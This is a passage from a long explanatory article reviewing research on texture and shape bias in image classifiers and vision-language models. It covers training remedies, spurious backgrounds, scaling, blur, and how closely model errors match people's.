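BagNets classify images using only small squares, so their accuracy roughly indicates how much local information the repainting removed. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, a BagNet with 9-pixel squares had the correct label among its top five answers for 10.0% of repainted test pictures. The same architecture reached 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet. With 33-pixel squares, accuracy on repainted pictures was 48.9%, so the repainting leaves many small contours intact. ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, probably because it could also use larger patterns.

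Mixing the two collections avoided most of the loss. A network trained on both was right on 74.6% of photographs, and on 76.7% after further training on photographs alone. A system for drawing boxes around objects scored 75.1 out of 100 when built on this last network, compared with 70.7 when built on the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues credit the shape-based representation, but the system scored only 70.6 when built on the network trained solely on repainted pictures. Extra training may also explain part of the small gain in accuracy on photographs, since the mixed network had 105 more passes through its training pictures after its original ImageNet training.

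### Whether shape bias makes a network robust

The network trained on repainted pictures was also more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion the team tried, including noise and low contrast, although its training had included none of them. On a standard set of 15 kinds of corruption, training on both ordinary and repainted pictures cut a combined error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that noise, rain and snow easily disrupt texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable, so a network that uses shape should be robust.

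Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, point out that repainting the training pictures both makes texture unhelpful and makes the pictures more varied. To separate these effects, they trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet categories, combining ordinary photographs with several kinds of altered picture. One kind was edge drawings, which remove texture without adding variety of style. Each network classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly.

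| Pictures added to the photographs | Shape answers, of 100 conflict images | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Edge drawings in painting styles | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Blend of photographs and styled edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly worse on corrupted pictures. The most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers, after the ordinary network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from varied styles in pictures that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

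They then took a network trained only on photographs and adjusted only the settings that scale and shift each filter's responses. Adjusting these on blurred pictures raised its accuracy on such pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted pictures raised its number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. These gains suggest that ordinary training produces many of the necessary features but gives them too little weight. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the network has to be adjusted on each distortion in advance.

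### Cropping, colour and noise

If variety is what helps, simpler ways of altering photographs might work as well as paintings. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested several in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, including random cropping, which is standard in ImageNet training. It shows the network a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph, enlarged to full size. A small rectangle from a picture of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline. When they always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the three other CNNs they tried.

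They then returned to random crops and added changes one after another:

| Training | Shape bias | Conflict images named by shape | Named by texture | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
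| The same, applied more often and for longer | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of conflict images that the network named by shape more than tripled, so the score didn't rise merely because the network got worse at recognizing texture. But nearly all the improvement on sketches had come by the time shape bias reached 36%. Raising it to 62% added less than a point on sketches and lowered accuracy on photographs by almost five points.

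The same experiments help to explain why some networks trained without labels look more human. How the pictures were altered during training evidently mattered more than whether they had labels. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. But SimCLR's training distorts colours and blurs pictures, and a label-trained network given the same treatment had a shape bias of 40.4%. Exemplar, another method without labels, had a shape bias of 14.4%.

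### Starting with an infant's eyesight

Children don't begin with sharp, full-colour photographs. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected decades of measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training pictures. The pictures improve as training goes on, in three respects at once:

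- Visual acuity, which they imitate by blurring the picture less and less.
- Colour vision, which they imitate by mixing a grey copy with the colour original.
- Contrast sensitivity, which takes longer to mature than acuity and needs a more elaborate procedure.

The colour step is a weighted average, where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult:

picture = (1 − S) · grey copy + S · colour original

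To simulate contrast sensitivity, they break the picture down into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and delete every wave whose power is below a threshold. The threshold starts no higher than 0.04% of the strongest wave's power and falls as simulated age increases. Deleting the faint waves removes much of the picture's texture but keeps its overall layout, which the strong broad waves carry.

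On a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions with different settings of the diet. The first reached a shape bias of 90%. The second reached 83% but was 4.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network. The third reached 70% with an accuracy of 65.0%, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy on photographs. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

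The researchers chose the settings by trying combinations on a smaller collection and looking at accuracy and shape bias, so a high score there is partly due to that selection. But shape bias was also high on two larger collections, where they used the same settings without further tuning.

Earlier attempts to imitate infant vision had concentrated on blur. Here, blur did little by itself:

| What matures during training | Shape bias |
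|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The order of the training pictures also matters. When Lu and colleagues gave a network the same degraded pictures in shuffled order, it made fewer shape-based choices. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, in which a cue that already gives the right answers leaves little signal for learning another. A network that first sees pictures with little texture has to learn other cues, so texture may add less when it appears later. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and the advantage of contrast could also come from having weak texture for longer.

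(Lu and colleagues also note that strong shape bias appeared at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to when children show theirs. The simulated age depends on their choice to count one pass through the pictures as two months, so not much rests on the match.)

The diet also made networks more robust, with about twice the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under severe noise, blur or bad weather. Most of this gain again came from maturing contrast, though maturing acuity helped with some kinds of blur. Mummadi and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that shape bias caused the robustness, since the diet also exposes the network to many versions of each picture.

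### Thirty-two versions of ResNet-50

Adversarial training has a different aim. It protects a network from tiny, deliberately misleading changes by training it on the worst ones it can find. For each picture, the training procedure searches for the change d that does most damage:

worst-case loss = largest value of loss(picture + d), with d no larger than a set limit

Adversarial training alters each training image slightly to raise the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The loss has no term for shape, yet this training raises shape bias on the original conflict images.

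Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, to see whether such increases in shape preference were real. The set included a baseline, twelve adversarially trained networks, eight trained on mixed or partly masked pictures, five trained on pictures with distorted texture, three trained with methods designed to promote shape, and three that learned by matching altered copies of a picture. By the old score, the adversarially trained networks had moved further towards shape than the networks trained to promote it. On REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures, the adversarially trained networks showed no significant change in preference and were no more sensitive to either cue.

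Adversarial training probably teaches a network to give less weight to fine surface patterns because tiny changes can easily disrupt them. On the conflict images, fewer texture answers are enough to raise the shape score. By contrast, the networks trained on mixed or masked pictures recognised both shape and texture better, an improvement that the ratio of shape to texture can hide.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the old score fails because it did not rise significantly for the methods that promote shape, whereas their own score did. This is weaker evidence than the adversarial result, which comes from twelve networks and does not depend on what the researchers expected of each training method. Each of the two smallest groups contained three networks, too few for a non-significant result to mean much, and training on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures had certainly raised the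 old score. It is also somewhat circular to validate a test by whether it confirms its designers' expectations.

The apparent trade-off between shape use and accuracy depends on how cue use is measured. On the old score, ResNet-50s with more texture bias tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, much like what Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found. When separate pictures tested each cue, the more accurate networks were better at recognising both shape and texture.

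### Hidden shapes and anagrams

Training on repainted photographs rewards networks for ignoring transferred styles, which is most of what they must do to classify the conflict images by shape. Two other tests measure shape use differently.

Lu and colleagues tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene are arranged to form a large, recognisable shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape 8.7% of the time. One trained on repainted pictures reached only 14.3% despite its high shape bias, and its internal representations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. The most shape-biased network trained on the developmental diet reached 36.2%, a substantial improvement on a test quite unlike its training, though it still missed most of the shapes. It named the scene instead of the shape in 20% of pictures, compared with around 60% for other models.

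The anagrams are a stricter test, because the same tiles form both animals. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and a rule that passes on only the strongest responses in each layer all raised shape bias but improved anagram scores little or not at all. Stronger adversarial training raised shape bias further but left the anagram score unchanged. The anagrams' unfamiliar style is a weak explanation for why the networks trained on repainted pictures gained so little, since they had seen thousands of painting styles. These networks had probably learned to use contours more than texture, but not to use how the contours are arranged across the whole object.

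Some methods described as shape-biased have even less evidence to support them. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread out the positions that a CNN's pooling layers combine. This change raised the score on silhouettes by half a point but lowered it by almost a point on sketches and 12.8 points on dog breeds.

### Birds on the wrong background

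Repainting an image doesn't change what its background shows, so spurious backgrounds need other remedies. Researchers usually test these on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Waterbirds and landbirds can each appear on either background, which makes four groups, but in the training pictures most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. The usual measure is accuracy in the group where the model does worst, because a high average can hide poor accuracy in one group.

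One remedy is to make every group count equally, however few pictures it has:

loss = (average loss in group 1 + … + average loss in group 4) / 4

The cow example shows why this can work. Grass pointed to the right class in 950 photographs and the wrong one in 50. If the loss on each exception is multiplied by 19, the two groups push the model's weight on grass equally in opposite directions from the first step. Grass no longer helps, while the cow's body helps in both groups. However, a large network can memorise the 50 exceptions. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 19 has little effect. Someone also has to know about the grass and label the groups, so the method can't be used for a cue that nobody has noticed.

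A remedy that needs less computation keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird are unrelated. This can work only if the earlier layers already represent the bird well, and they apparently do. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested ordinary networks on birds with the background removed and reported worst-group accuracy close to 94%, only slightly below that of a network trained on such pictures from the start.

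In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), refitting the last layer raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 72.9% to 92.6%, with only a small loss in the common groups. The same procedure did less well on photographs of skin growths, where the spurious cue was a patch in some pictures. Accuracy on malignant growths without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign growths without a patch dropped considerably, so part of the gain may have come from calling more growths malignant rather than telling them apart better. According to the paper, a better worst-group score may not mean that the network has stopped using the unwanted features.

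Texture bias has a similar remedy in principle. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested a ResNet-50 that identified the shape in only 16% of conflict images. A simple readout, fitted to a late layer of the same network using other conflict images, identified it in 66%. As in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments with corner digits, the network had encoded much of the useful information but made little use of it in its final decision.

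### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real collections have many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a collection with two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars by their body type. In the 8,000 training pictures, both the background and a second object tend to match the type of car. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other, and that the same happened with shortcuts in ImageNet.

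The two-input classifier from the previous section, with a third input added, gives an idea of why. Let the background have size 3, the extra object size 2 and the car's body size 1, and let all three always point to the right answer. As with the cows, each cue's share of the margin is proportional to the square of its size:

| | Background | Extra object | Car body |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues available | 64% | 29% | 7% |
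| Background made useless | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Removing the background nearly triples the car body's share of the influence, but most of the influence the background had goes to the other shortcut. This classifier would appear fixed on a test that varies only the background. But it would now misclassify a city car on a city street beside a misleading object, an image the original classifier would have gotten right.

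Something like this may have happened to the network trained on repainted photographs. Blur was the only distortion that hurt it more than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Texture no longer helped it classify images, and the easiest cue to use instead may not have been the outline of the whole animal.

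### Better scores and better recognition

Adversarial training is the clearest case of training that raised a score without improving the ability the score was supposed to measure. It made networks more resistant to small attacks and their metamers easier for people to recognise, but it did not improve the networks' ability to recognise shape. Training on repainted pictures and using stronger augmentation each led networks to name more objects by their contours, and augmentation also helped with sketches. Networks can do both without using the whole outline, however, and training on repainted pictures brought little or no gain on the anagrams, which depend on how the parts are arranged.

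Refitting a network's last layer can't make it detect new features, because the earlier layers stay the same. It can still correct mistakes, such as classifying waterbirds as landbirds because they are standing on land. For backgrounds, this may be enough, if someone has identified the misleading cue and checked that no other cue has replaced it.

The developmental diet is the training change most likely to have taught a ResNet-50 to use larger shapes, because its advantage extended to the hidden shapes. Doshi and colleagues' 86 models did not include a network trained this way, so it is unknown whether such a network can use the arrangement of identical parts.

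## Larger models, larger datasets and language supervision

The developmental diet changed the training of fairly small networks. Meanwhile, companies trained much larger models on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, mostly for reasons unrelated to texture. By 2023, some of these models had a shape bias close to people's, but their errors were still quite different from people's errors.

### The rise in scores

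The standard ResNet-50 was trained on about a million photographs, and CLIP, in 2021, on 400 million captioned ones. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) presented ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on about 4 billion images. After further training on ImageNet, one version had a shape bias of 87% on the original conflict images, the highest recorded at the time.

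The record lasted a few months. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned Google's image generator Imagen into a classifier and measured a shape bias of 99%. The same benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures also gives each model's accuracy and its error consistency with people (Cohen's kappa, as before):

| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
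|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 | 56% |
| CLIP (2021) | 57% | 0.28 | 71% |
| ViT-22B (2023) | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| Imagen as a classifier (2023) | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |

ViT-22B was more accurate than people and classified images by shape far more often than CLIP did, but its errors were no more similar to people's than CLIP's were.

CLIP's shape bias is also less definite than the table suggests. Jaini and colleagues got 57% by averaging over 80 ways of phrasing the category names, but 80% with the single phrase "a bad photo of a" before each name, which also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 71% to 55%. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) got about 60% in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* whether they used the usual phrase "a photo of a", the bare category name or the average of 80 phrases, so the 80% may be due to Jaini and colleagues'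 unusual phrase.

It's hard to tell what raised the scores, because the large models differ from ResNet-50 in architecture, size, data and training task. Some of Gavrikov and colleagues' results help to separate these factors. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of about 20%, no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures had not made this CNN favour shape. The CLIP versions that reached 60% were vision transformers, but they were also larger.

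Larger transformers did not always have a higher shape bias either. EVA-02-CLIP, a later model of the same kind, scored 66% with 5 billion weights and 58% with 8 billion, although the larger version was slightly more accurate. The larger version also took in larger images. Further training on ImageNet's labels lowered a CLIP model's shape bias from 60% to 32%, but ViT-22B kept a high shape bias after the same kind of training.

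### How an image generator classifies

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the picture. A text-to-image generator can instead estimate the probability of the picture given each label. If all the categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label is the one that gives the picture the highest probability.

Imagen learned by taking a captioned picture with noise added and estimating what the picture looked like without it. To classify a picture, Jaini and colleagues add noise to it and have Imagen estimate the original 16 times, once for each category. Each time the prompt is "a bad photo of a" followed by a category name. They repeat this with different amounts of noise and choose the category with the smallest error:

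error(category) = average of w(t) · Σ (pixel of the picture − pixel of the estimate)²

Here t is the amount of noise, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and the sum covers all the pixels. The weight w(t) is e^(−7t), which is about 0.50 when t is 0.1 and 0.03 when t is 0.5, so lightly noised pictures count most.

The argument for recognising things with a generative model is an old one. A classifier may rely on a shortcut because it needs only the features that separate the categories in its training data, whereas a generator has to account for the whole image. In 1867 Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain infers the likely causes of what reaches the eye, which would require some generative model of the world. If generative models made errors like people's, that would indirectly support his proposal.

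Two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had similar shape results, at 93% and 92%. Individual people range from 92% to 99%. On the conflict images, the generators' errors were more like people's than like those of ordinary classifiers. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures and had trouble producing an upside-down dog on request. The method is impractical for classifying pictures because the generator has to run at least once for every category, and Imagen and Stable Diffusion need many rounds for each.

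Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise caused the shape bias. Noise hides fine detail first, including much of a texture, so a model trained on noisy pictures would have to use coarser structure. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test pictures too. But in the second case accuracy fell from 56% to 43%, and error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18, so the network's mistakes had not become more like people's.

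### Blurring the test pictures

Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, while the models it was compared with usually receive at least 224 by 224. Shrinking a picture from 224 by 224 to 64 by 64 leaves about 8% of the pixels and removes fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, asked whether this simpler difference alone could explain why Imagen's answers looked so human.

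They took a version of CLIP that had learned from about 2 billion captioned pictures, left its weights untouched and blurred the test pictures. Their blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

weight of a neighbour ∝ e^(−distance² / 2σ²)

A larger σ means a stronger blur. At σ = 2.5 pixels, stripes that repeat every 30 pixels keep about 87% of their contrast, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep 29%, and those that repeat every 5 pixels keep less than 1%. The blur therefore fades textures such as fur and brickwork but leaves the outline of a large object visible.

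| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 and enlarged again | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, pictures blurred at σ = 2.5 | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |

With blurred pictures and no additional training, CLIP, which is not a generative model, matched people's shape bias and accuracy, and its pattern of errors was closer to people's than Imagen's was. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures slightly more for a standard ResNet-101, its shape bias reached 80%, about the same as that of Jaini and colleagues' noise-trained network. Blurring raised both shape bias and error consistency in almost all the models Wolff and colleagues tried.

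The increase in shape bias is the less surprising result, because blur damages the texture in the conflict images more than the shape, and fewer texture answers are enough to raise the score. Shape bias kept rising with stronger blur, while error consistency peaked and then fell, as expected if a certain amount of blur matches human vision and more does not.

Part of the gain in error consistency could come from accuracy, because blurring brought CLIP's accuracy down to people's and so raised the limit on kappa. For accuracies of 78% and 72%, kappa can be at most 0.84. Multiplying 0.28 by 1/0.84 gives 0.33, still short of 0.37, so the better match in accuracy probably explains some of the gain and not all of it. (This is a rough calculation, because it treats the 17 sets as one.)

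Wolff and colleagues make a good case that Imagen's agreement with people's errors doesn't depend on its being a generator. Two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had an error consistency of only 0.26 and 0.23, below that of CLIP with ordinary pictures. Wolff and colleagues' explanation accounts for less of the shape bias, which was above 90% in both models even though they took in pictures 512 and 256 pixels wide. Both models first convert the picture into a compressed code, which may also lose fine detail, but the blurring experiments didn't test that.

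### What a person sees in a fifth of a second

Blurring may work because the people in these experiments never received all the detail either. The optics of the eye blur the image slightly, and the first stages of the visual system weaken some patterns more than others. Researchers measure this with striped patterns:

contrast sensitivity = 1 / faintest contrast at which a person still sees the stripes

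People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have unlimited time to look. When a picture appears only briefly, they are most sensitive to broader stripes and less sensitive to fine ones than before. In the benchmark, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds.

Wolff and colleagues calculated sensitivity at 200 milliseconds from a formula that D. H. Kelly published in 1979, then looked for the blur that best matched it. That blur had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, which had also given the highest error consistency. They gave broad patterns more weight because natural images contain more of them, but the result did not depend on the exact weighting.

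They also filtered the pictures with the human sensitivity curve. CLIP's error consistency was then 0.365, statistically no different from its score with the best blur. This is the strongest result in the study because the curve comes from measurements of human vision. The researchers chose the best blur by trying several strengths on the benchmark, so the score with that blur could partly reflect that choice.

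Wolff and colleagues had a program adjust the 12,544 settings of another filter to maximise agreement with people on fewer than 12,000 pictures. They tested the filter on the same pictures, so its agreement score of 0.38 is probably a little too high. The program could have produced almost any filter, but it produced one that mainly removes fine detail.

So some of the earlier disagreement between people and models arose because they were, in effect, shown different pictures. This doesn't show that people prefer shape only because they get a short look, since the children in the dax experiment sorted real toys by shape with no 200-millisecond limit. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer exposures, at which people make fewer mistakes and move their eyes around the picture.

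Inspired by infant vision, Lu and colleagues degraded the training pictures, but blur alone had little effect. Blurring only the test pictures works better, and Wolff and colleagues suggest this is because a network trained on blurred pictures learns to handle blur, so blur no longer causes it to make the same mistakes as people.

### Accuracy against agreement

A perfect model can't have perfect error consistency with people who make mistakes. Wolff and colleagues worked out the best possible combinations of the two scores. They started by rewriting kappa:

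κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Here p is the model's accuracy, q is a person's accuracy, and r is the share of pictures that both get right. In the earlier example, two observers are each right on 80% of 1,000 pictures and share 100 errors, so r is 0.70 and the formula again gives 0.375.

Suppose a model may get exactly k pictures right. To agree with people as far as possible, it should get right roughly the k pictures that most people got right and miss the others. Repeating the calculation for every k and combining the different kinds of picture gives a curve, which Wolff and colleagues call the frontier. (They credit GPT-5 Pro with deriving the formula and the exact rule for choosing the pictures.)

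The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum falls, reaching zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak is well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another because individuals make mistakes that most others don't. A model that followed the majority would avoid these mistakes, and so would agree with each person more than two people agree with each other. Even the blurred CLIP model is far below the maximum for its accuracy, so models could become more human-like without losing accuracy.

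Wolff and colleagues think the conflict has a cause beyond arithmetic. They argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy "is bound to use features that humans do not use", so its behaviour should generally differ from people's. Removing information that people don't have, as blurring does, may then make the machine rely more on human features, with some loss of accuracy.

A very accurate model doesn't have to use different cues from people, though it seems plausible that many do. Someone who looks at a picture for two seconds will identify it more accurately than someone who sees it for a fifth of a second, yet both may go by the outline. A model could likewise use the same cues as people but detect them more precisely and miss them less often. Its error consistency with people would still be low if it hardly ever made a mistake. To find out which cues it uses, researchers have to make its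 task harder until it fails about as often as people, or test the cues directly.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model that answers questions usually has two parts. An image encoder, often from CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the original conflict images and asked which of 16 listed categories best described each one. They also asked the models for short descriptions, which a program matched to the nearest category.

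In the multiple-choice test, 18 of the 19 models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. The exception was GPT-4V, at 48%, which also refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. Short descriptions gave similar results for most models, but two had a shape bias near 38%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures don't describe the far more capable models of late 2026.

Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise that the models relied on shape more than a typical image classifier does. But comparing them with ResNet-50, at 22%, overstates what language contributed, because their encoders already favoured shape. Of the 11 models compared with their own encoders, seven showed no significant difference in shape bias. Two of the other four had a higher shape bias and two had a lower one, with changes between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. Larger language models didn't consistently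 increase shape bias either. LLaVA-NeXT scored 59%, 57% and 56% with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion weights.

The language part did affect how the models chose an answer. Three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined gave nearly all the probability to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 18% of images. If such a model called the elephant-skinned cat a cat, "elephant" would therefore seldom be its second choice, even though the encoder's output had information about both.

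Prompts can change how much a model relies on shape or texture. The researchers asked for "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image, then had another language model write and revise prompts, using the resulting scores as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 normally had a shape bias of 68%, and prompts moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on accuracy. Because the search used the test images themselves, it shows that such prompts exist but does not show how well they would work on other images.

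People resist such instructions too. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape, they still had a shape bias of about 70%. Changing the images shifted the models' shape bias much more than changing the prompt. Adding random noise to the images raised InternVL-Chat's shape bias to 92%, while cutting them into a 28 by 28 grid and shuffling the squares lowered it to 6%. Wolff and colleagues later found that blur had a similar effect to noise.

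On the original conflict images, the large models of 2021 to 2023 chose shape more often than standard CNNs. But size alone wasn't enough, training with captions didn't raise a ResNet-50's shape score, and blur could raise the score as much as years of scaling. A model could also score higher by using only local shape. The anagram test results for SigLIP and DINOv2 are better evidence that some large-scale training also teaches models to use the arrangement of parts.

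### Shapes without names

A model may recognise a cat's outline because it has seen and read about cats many times. To test shape recognition apart from familiar categories, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected shapes that have no names. A program took a random photograph, kept the pixels above a certain brightness or colour value, and cut out one connected blob. The shapes are irregular, like coastlines or stains.

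Each model saw one shape and had to pick the matching shape from three options, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the shapes were white on black and had the same orientation, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 91 to 100% of the time. When the researchers rotated the shapes and filled both shape and background with new textures, accuracy fell to between 55% and 83%. With outlines of familiar objects, accuracy was 63 to 92% under the same changes. People made no mistakes in any of these conditions.

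The models had a similar problem with textures. They correctly matched flat patches of texture across different shapes and backgrounds 59 to 88% of the time, compared with 98% for people. Matching materials across objects and lighting in realistic three-dimensional scenes was harder for people, who were right 93% of the time. The models did about as well as with the flat patches, at 59 to 91%, and the best of them, GPT-4o, came close to people. So when the pictures were abstract, the models were worse than people at both texture and shape.

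Eppel and colleagues think the models represent pictures largely through concepts that have words. In one experiment, a model described each shape separately, and a second model chose the match from the descriptions alone. On the hardest abstract shapes, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time from descriptions and 79% from pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better from descriptions, at 68% against 58%. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that a model gets nothing from a picture beyond what it can describe, and describing one shape at a time may have made it look more carefully. But if the models had much better access to the exact contours than the descriptions gave, seeing the pictures should have helped more.

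A much simpler network trained only for this task was always right, so the limitation isn't inherent in neural networks. It seems to start partly in the encoders. DINOv2's description of the whole picture gave the right match only 35% of the time on the hardest abstract shapes. Training a small network to extract shape information from that description raised accuracy to 63%, and doing the same for CLIP raised it from 40% to 80%. As in several earlier experiments, a better readout improved accuracy considerably but left a gap. DINOv2 had done well on the animal anagrams, so a model that can use the arrangement of a familiar animal's parts may still fail to match an arbitrary outline.

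### New categories from a few examples

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) ran tests closer to the dax experiment in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*. They photographed simple solids, such as cubes and cones, in four colours and taught three vision-language models new names for them. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. In another, the model saw several objects, one of which differed in shape and another in colour, and had to pick the odd one out.

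The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, generally relied on shape, and did so more strongly when they learned the names from photographs than when they read descriptions such as "a red cube". With written examples, the models tended to favour whichever property came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that this could be a reasonable inference about language. A writer who mentions an object's colour first may think that colour matters, whereas a photograph shows every property at once.

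The pattern wasn't uniform, since in the odd-one-out task two of the three models relied on shape more with text than with pictures. Like Ritter's earlier test of CNNs, the experiment tested shape against colour rather than texture. It adds the finding that the same model can form a category differently depending on whether the examples are pictures or written descriptions.

### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

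Large models do well on the older sets of distorted photographs, but this is less impressive than it used to be, because models trained on billions of pictures from the web have already been trained on many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that should be rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs with matching colours. Another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other images. The others add digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

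The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 everyday categories. People had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, much longer than in the older benchmark, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best person and the best model performed about equally well on the mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboard. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models somewhat, but this could hardly explain the larger gaps.

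Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or exceed people at recognising distorted pictures, even with distortions the models have probably never seen. Only a few years earlier, people had been far better than networks at this. The models still missed some of the information in the pictures, because training one large model on these exact distortions raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

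Error consistency (kappa) between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on older pictures, so greater accuracy brought no general convergence in errors. Li and colleagues take the range as a sign that the models succeed by different strategies, but it doesn't establish that, because differences in accuracy limit how high kappa can be.

Across these studies, scale improved models' accuracy much more than it increased the overlap between their errors and people's. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.21 with people, and ViT-22B, trained on thousands of times as many pictures, had 0.26. Blurring the pictures shown to a CLIP model raised its error consistency by 0.09 without changing the model.

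### Larger models and misleading backgrounds

Li and colleagues suspect that the models in their test succeeded partly by using background pixels, although they did not test this. If a sticker hides most of a bird, the sky around it is useful evidence, but relying on the background causes mistakes when the background is unusual.

CLIP had seemed less prone than networks trained on ImageNet to mistakes caused by spurious features. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Qizhou Wang and colleagues argued that the usual tests target spurious correlations in ImageNet, which may not be present in CLIP's training data. They grouped animal photographs by background and looked for animals that a CLIP model recognized much less accurately against one background than another, such as polar bears on grass rather than snow. Other CLIP models had trouble with the same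 backgrounds, but networks trained on ImageNet were much less affected.

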